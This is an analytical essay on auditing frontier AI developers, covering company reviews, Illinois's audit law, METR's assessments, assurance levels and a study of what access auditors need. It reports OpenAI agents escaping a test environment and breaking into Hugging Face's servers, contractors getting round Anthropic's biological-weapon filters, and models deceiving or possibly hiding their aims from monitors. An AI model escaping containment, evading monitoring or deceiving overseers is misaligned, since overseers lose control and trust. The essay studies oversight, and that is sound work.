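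AstraZeneca had trouble deciding what the audit should cover. Internal audit staff feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians objected that a broad one would add bureaucracy to long-established methods. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using standard statistics. The company responded by listing examples of what the audit covered. It included an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test used during data analysis.

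The examples helped teams classify their own work, but they did not give the company a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business units to pick projects for close examination. This is a serious weakness because a unit could leave out a troublesome project or simply not think of its software as AI.

Setting common standards was also difficult because AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently. Research staff, many of whom work with patients, understood risk as harm to patients, whereas commercial staff thought of contracts and money. Purchased systems were a bigger problem, because the auditors asked how training data had been collected and cleaned, and AstraZeneca often couldn't find out from outside vendors. One participant asked a partner for the data and didn't get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company holds only its in-house systems to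 a standard, teams may outsource the risky ones.

The audit changed some behaviour before it began. Managers discussed the principles with their teams, and business areas set up ways to show that they were complying. Several interviewees thought preparing for the audit was taking too much attention, yet parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document once the audit was under way.

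Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system improved, and they accept that an audit without technical tests can't verify what such systems do. One employee, surprised to be discussing only basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, reasonably asked what this had to do with AI. In the photo booth example, testing reveals the detector's unequal performance, but AstraZeneca's audit did not include testing.

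### Before training, staff use and release

Frontier developers do test their models, at great length. Their difficulty has been when to hold the review and what power to give it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Senior management can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

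Internal reviews can produce results that are inconvenient for the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's own assessment had placed a model at the Critical threshold for the first time. Given suitable tools, Astra could discover new weaknesses in many kinds of hardened system and work out how to attack them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. The finding obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, though it could also be read as advertising.

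A review tied to a model's release misses what happens before then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applied its risk process to released models, but only in some cases to models used internally. Two months later, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests, and that OpenAI responded by rewriting its framework and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards).

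OpenAI also changed how it responds to suspected problems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes automated monitors that alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. This is stricter than letting reviewers recommend a pause, because work must now stop while the teams are still unsure, and someone has to justify restarting it.

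*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a test report, which lists results and leaves readers to draw a conclusion, a safety case requires its writers to commit to a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it. Anthropic's chapter on misalignment takes a similar approach with its eight numbered claims.

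In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It had also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

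An argument of this kind is more credible if someone has tried hard to refute it, and Anthropic has made that attempt part of its own process. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a draft of an internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report while examining the report, along with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. The internal reviewers therefore had at least one reader whom Anthropic did not employ.

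For the August report, Anthropic also used an instance of its Mythos 5 model as a reviewer, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The model judged the section largely faithful but made three criticisms. It wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed all description of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.

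Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, though it did not delay the report to deal with them more fully. No employee could have searched so much material in 24 minutes, and the criticisms were specific enough to be useful. But the reviewer was a Claude model assessing whether Claude models are dangerous. The review would be least reliable if those models had hidden aims, which is also when Anthropic would most need it.

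### Eleven months without filters

The August report also describes a failure that is a good test of internal review, because Anthropic had all the advantages of an insider. The company runs classifiers, automated filters that block attempts to get help with biological weapons. It released the first models with these filters in May 2025, but the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers had no such filtering until April 2026.

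About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but by Anthropic's account many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer.

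Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a person had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

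That is fairly reassuring, but staff read only 30 of the flagged red-teaming transcripts. The figures imply there were about 378, so they read roughly one in twelve. Anthropic also acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have looked like everyone else's in the group. If 24 of the 378 transcripts had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in eight.

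Anthropic's staff could have examined the platforms at any time, so secrecy played no part in the original mistake. But when the company published its February report, with the gap still open, it had not considered the platforms as a possible source of risk. It was watching other places. What appears to be the same report has separate sections on monitoring staff use of its coding tool and on checking proposed code changes. In Raji and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of scoping and mapping, much like AstraZeneca's missing inventory. Better testing would not have caught it, because nobody had listed the platforms as something to test.

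Anthropic has since corrected the February assessment, raising its estimate of the risk its models posed then from very low to low. It also concluded that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a sensible response, since finding one problem that a review missed is reason to doubt the rest of that review.

Anthropic disclosed another failed search that August. Staff had looked for incidents and missed some, which the company found only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company already had the evidence, so access can't explain why the first search missed them. A plausible explanation is that the outsider's request made people ask a different question, or ask it more carefully. If so, outside scrutiny can improve an internal review before the outsider has examined anything.

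Outside information helped in another case on the same contractor platforms. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. The contractors had used it to run models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

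Almost all of this is public only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind in his post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because the company had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His praise assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the report can't check. METR, which saw more than the public did, later agreed that the risk from misalignment was low but found the report far from adequate for ruling misalignment out.

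### Who the reviewer works for

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. This can happen without dishonesty, because a reviewer whose salary, promotion and access depend on the company may soften the wording or let a doubtful point go.

Management also controls the standard that reviewers apply. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but the company changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August it wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, as The Next Web noted. There may be good reasons for the change, but even an independent-minded reviewer who applied the new wording could well have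 reached the opposite verdict from one who applied the old wording.

A recent dispute over a reviewer's position took place at OpenAI. On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* covered reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave its account a week later.

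ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both versions of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not describe the information or explain what the researchers had done with it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

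The public evidence does not show who is right, and both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing work he sincerely believes his job requires. A company that admits outside examiners needs such rules, because without them it will show the examiners less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR would be among the first evaluators to work inside the company, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply wanted to keep METR out.

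The effect on the remaining staff may not depend on who is right. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator, and unless OpenAI has told them more than it told the public, they don't know exactly what was prohibited. A cautious employee will share less. The three researchers said they feared this, writing that communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement.

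Employees can also resign and speak publicly. When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, 2026). People who resign no longer have to worry about a manager's opinion, but they lose the access that made their criticism well informed.

### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 protects some current employees who raise concerns. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence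 that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This lets an internal reviewer bypass an obstructive manager, though the reports still go to the people who run the company.

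SB 53's protection is narrow in two respects. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The protected recipients also include the attorney general but not independent evaluators or journalists. An OpenAI researcher who took evidence of a catastrophic danger to METR would therefore lack the strong claim under SB 53 that they would have had if they had taken it to the attorney general.

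The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. The AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, it protects people who go straight to the press.

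## What an outside audit is measured against

An external audit is an examination by an independent party against a stated standard, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. Passing an audit could mean that an AI developer obeyed a law, kept its own promises, described its evidence fairly, or built something acceptably safe. A company can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

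An audit of legal compliance is the simplest to carry out. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check, among other things, whether a large developer has published a safety framework and reviews it every year. The models of a company that passes might still be dangerous, because the law requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk but doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

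A company's own promises can be stricter than the law. Anthropic, for example, has set itself an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company can show that it is reliable by keeping every promise, but neither that nor crossing a threshold establishes how dangerous its models are.

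An examiner can also ask whether the company has described its evidence fairly. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) published a review of that argument in May. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about the use of the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

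METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. If Anthropic had counted the survey answers correctly, the report would have been accurate on that point, but the survey would still have been weak evidence.

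The most important and hardest question for an audit is whether a system is acceptably safe. Answering it requires estimating the risk and deciding how much risk is tolerable. METR's reviews of Anthropic deal mostly with the estimate. They reach judgements such as "low", but a low risk may still be too high when the possible harm is a catastrophe. A favourable judgement shows that informed people who examined certain evidence on a certain date thought the danger was small.

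### Tests and investigations

Much of what outside examiners do is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do, rather than auditing. In September, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests itself, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

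METR called this assessment preliminary. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Even a much longer evaluation would only have described the model's abilities. METR would also have needed a standard for release to judge whether Anthropic should have released a model with those abilities.

An incident investigation starts with something that has already gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three people investigated on METR's behalf: Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They had agreed to answer seven questions. OpenAI did not pay them but could redact their report. They stated that OpenAI had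 cut nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. An auditor comparing OpenAI's conduct with its written rules would have had little reason to look for that motive. But the investigators were explaining one event. OpenAI could have been breaking its own safety framework elsewhere, and their seven questions would not necessarily have led them to it.

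### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers. He did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the law resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

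The audit requirement uses California's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It also covers companies that have started training a model of that size but not finished, and the computing total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A company that first qualifies after the audits begin has 90 days before the requirement applies, and must then hire an auditor every year. A company does not need an audit if all its models stay below the computing threshold, however capable they are.

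The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the signed version, limits the audit to one section of the law. That section covers the safety framework, the transparency report for each new model, the regular summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state, and the ban on misleading statements. Developers' duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor has to consider incidents only as far as the company's framework deals with them.

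The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report, signed by the lead auditor, stating whether the developer has "substantially complied". In it, the auditor must explain any material deviation and the reasons for it, describe the audit's method and the information used, and assess in detail the developer's internal controls, meaning the procedures and responsibilities management uses to make sure staff follow the rules.

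Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow.

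No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, as the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains, although the developer must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The engrossed text exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

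Only the attorney general can sue. A large developer that fails to have the audit done, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine is a weak deterrent. A published finding that the company broke its own safety rules might deter it more.

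### A weak promise, faithfully kept

Suppose a developer's framework has only one test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test is fifty multiple-choice questions, and the company will treat a model as dangerous only if it answers all of them correctly. The framework addresses every topic that Illinois requires. The company runs the test on schedule, keeps the results, puts a senior manager in charge and releases a model that scored 49. The auditor confirms all this and signs a favourable report.

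The Act gives the auditor little room to object. Its provision on recommendations covers the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". The auditor might therefore suggest keeping better records of the quiz, but has no duty to say whether the quiz is any good. A rival that promised weekly tests by outside virologists and missed three of them would get a worse report and might have to pay a penalty. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that promising less is the easiest way to avoid a violation.

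Some other provisions push companies towards stronger frameworks. A developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so the company with the quiz would have to explain publicly how its method fits with them. It also can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But these provisions depend on recognised standards to compare the quiz with. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from finance, where such standards govern how auditors gather and weigh evidence. Separate accounting rules determine what a company's accounts must contain. Frontier AI mostly has no equivalent of those accounting rules beyond what each company writes for itself.

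Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a broader version of this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, where auditors often couldn't judge the quality of the work directly. So they examined each organisation's systems for controlling its own work, and organisations learned to produce what auditors could check. Power thought staff might produce paperwork for the auditors that had little to do with their real work, or the demands of the audit might take over and distort the work itself.

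The Illinois law is open to Power's criticism because it requires the auditor to assess internal controls in detail but not to test any models. The AstraZeneca employee who wondered what checking documents had to do with AI was making much the same complaint. An audit of controls can uncover dangers if the auditor tests whether the controls work. An auditor could quickly have found Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms by asking the company for a list of every way to reach its models, checking that the list was complete, and sending a forbidden request through each one. Confirming only that the company had a policy on filters would not have revealed them.

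### Should the evidence come first?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports outside auditing in principle but thinks the science is not yet ready for audits of the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She works at METR and helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, though the essay gives her personal views. She objects that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She also thinks it is hard to limit the risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI could suddenly become far more capable.

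An auditor in this position has very little to check. According to Cotra, companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Anthropic's numbered argument about misalignment is unusually well organised, but it partly supports her point. In Claim 6, Anthropic describes catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An auditor could find the reasoning for this strong or weak, but it is hard to imagine a document or test result that would prove the claim false.

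Cotra wants investigators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Developers could learn from one another's methods, which they find hard to do privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Anyone could compare an evaluator's conclusions with the evidence, which would make incompetent or overly friendly evaluators easier to spot.

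Her argument is strongest against audits of whether AI is safe, and much weaker against audits of whether a company keeps its promises. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs could already check whether its teams pause training over unresolved alerts, as the company says they must, without any theory of how AI might escape human control.

Another argument for examining companies before the science is ready is that examination can help produce the standards, as the work of review boards did for informed consent in medicine. METR's review in May is a modest example from AI. METR found the staff survey uninformative and recommended a larger sample, a different framing and finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning. If other reviewers ask for the same things and companies provide them, the industry will have a standard for such surveys.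 But reviewers might settle on whatever is easiest to measure, as Power feared, and a legal duty built on a poor measure would be hard to undo.

Cotra could accept much of this, because she also wants outsiders to investigate companies now. The remaining disagreement is about whether an outsider's verdict is useful when the public can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published six weeks after her essay, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

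METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and this is the kind of evidence Cotra most wants other scientists to see. When a company won't release it, the judgement of someone who has seen it is useful, though readers can't easily tell whether that judgement is good.

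### METR's review of October 2026

METR has also had to judge the risk of misalignment in Anthropic's models without a settled way to measure it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

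The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and called their review relatively lightweight. They had started before Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, clarifying some wording and improving part of its method, but did not change its conclusions.

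METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models with good aims. Anthropic's own argument relies on all three. Besides Claim 3, on hidden misalignment, it includes a claim that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and two claims about the chances of preventing harm if a model is misaligned. METR's main reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic would then have to rely more on the parts of its case that METR found less convincing.

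On alignment, Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is difficult because each of the narrower claims behind Claim 3 is that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Together these claims could make a strong case if they were independent, but they may not be, since one rests on experience with earlier models and another on Anthropic's assessment of the current ones. If models have become good at hiding their aims, both could be wrong for the same reason.

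The reviewers also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This doubt is more serious than a dispute over any one finding, because readers can learn very little from a "low" rating if the company would have given the same rating to a considerably more dangerous model.

Some of METR's concern came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, even someone who had read everything Anthropic published would have thought too highly of that monitoring.

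These doubts might not affect the result of an Illinois audit. The auditor would check whether Anthropic had carried out the assessments in its framework, published honest summaries and explained its redactions. The company could do all of that and still be unable to rule out misalignment.

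## What an outside examiner needs to see

METR could find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the public could not, because Anthropic had shown it unpublished examples. An examiner's conclusions depend heavily on such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty forms of access, from a model's weights to casual conversations with employees.

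The simplest form of access is black-box access, in which the examiner sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, much as a customer would. This is enough to learn whether the model answers a forbidden question. But if it refuses, the examiner can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. Examiners who want to know the worst a model could do therefore need a version with few or no safeguards.

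A language model also assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, but the text shows only the word it produced. An examiner who sees the probabilities can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie. The activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes on the way to an answer, may contain information that does not appear in the text. White-box access covers all the internal workings, including the weights, and grey-box access covers some of them.

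Other questions require evidence about the company. Training data can show whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. Logs show what happened when people used the model, if the company kept them. Internal documents show what managers decided, and interviews help to show whether staff carried out those decisions.

A reviewer who sees only documents can expose a badly designed experiment, but still has to trust that the company reported the results correctly. METR described a review of this kind in October 2025. Before releasing the model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had run experiments to find out whether a malicious actor could retrain it to be dangerous. METR studied the methods and results and made 17 recommendations, within a scope that OpenAI had kept narrow.

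Examiners also need time. Someone with two days and a million pages has, in practice, seen very little.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They do not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor can catch | What can still escape |
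|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs and probabilities from several versions of one system, control over its safeguards, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs |
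| 3 (high) | Several years | Internals of every model, training data, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

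At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. At level 2, the auditor checks some of those statements, for instance by rerunning some of the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its rules for a particular release. A level 3 auditor could state that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size had taken place. A level 4 auditor could say much the same even if the company were trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow the level 4 standard from arms control, and think it might one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

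They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, which is a small amount for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the Illinois audit.

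Much of the case for the higher levels rests on what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines a part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor who tested the biological filters on Anthropic's public products early in 2026 could have been right about those products and missed the contractor platforms. An auditor might also test a model in one configuration just before the company gives it new tools, or confirm that a public service is secure while the servers holding the weights are not.

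The top two levels are not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor would have to know that nothing important is missing. Even very small acts can have large consequences, since an engineer can disable a safety feature with a minor change and a thief can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor would have to account for how the company had used its chips, and the techniques for proving this are immature. The auditor would also need to monitor the company constantly, because a finding can become outdated almost at once. Finally, the auditor would need a way to inspect trade secrets without exposing them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

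The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they increase access, time, money and independence all at once, so an auditor with a limited budget can't use them to decide which of these to ask for first.

### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to separate the effects of access, data and computing power. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to reach a verdict from the information an auditor would have. They varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, the number of queries or transcripts it received, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

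The first of their three tasks was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two categories, and deliberately gave them gaps of different sizes. The probe had to estimate each classifier's gap using between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses to them.

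They scored the estimates by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the truth in either direction, so a lower score is better. Suppose three models have gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and an auditor estimates 0.12, 0.16 and 0.30. The errors are 0.02, 0.04 and zero, so the mean absolute error is 0.02.

Data mattered most here, along with enough computing power to use it. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

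A fairness gap is a difference in a model's outputs between groups, so looking at the model's activations is a poor substitute for checking its outputs for more people. If a model accepts about half of each group, an auditor who compares two people from each will typically misjudge the gap by about 0.5, which makes the estimate useless. With fifty people from each, the typical error falls to about 0.1.

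Access mattered much more in the second task, detecting a cheating developer. An auditor asks how the model treats one applicant, and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a different applicant. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the most similar case that the model had put in the opposite category with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell these substituted responses from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

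The measure for this task was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe that always ranks the two correctly has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.50.

With only the model's outputs, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "accept" contains no trace of the applicant it was really about. Adding the model's raw score, a measure of its confidence, raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Of the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, the one nearest the output added another 0.06 and the middle one added almost nothing. The one nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it still carried details of the applicant that later layers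 had discarded. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.7. That average includes probes with very little data, so a well-equipped auditor would do better, but access clearly didn't make the cheating obvious. The simulated developer also made detection easier by substituting the applicant but then revealing the model's true activations for the substitute. A determined cheat might try to forge the activations too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer.

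### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

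The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the one closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

Access to one layer worked almost as well as access to all of them, so a company might be able to limit what it shows auditors. However, results varied by model. Using the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on the Mistral model, where scores also kept improving as the probes were given deeper layers. A rule that gives auditors just enough access for one model could therefore give them too little for another.

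A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 may also flag far more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, among 1,000 replies it will catch nine lies and raise 99 false alarms, so an auditor would have to investigate 108 replies to find the nine lies.

More seriously, Goyal and colleagues found that the probes worked much less well on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one, a model falsely denied knowing something because the user had announced a harmful purpose. In another, it changed its answer under similar pressure, and in a third it misdescribed itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, the probes did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49 for the Llama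 model and 0.47 for Mistral.

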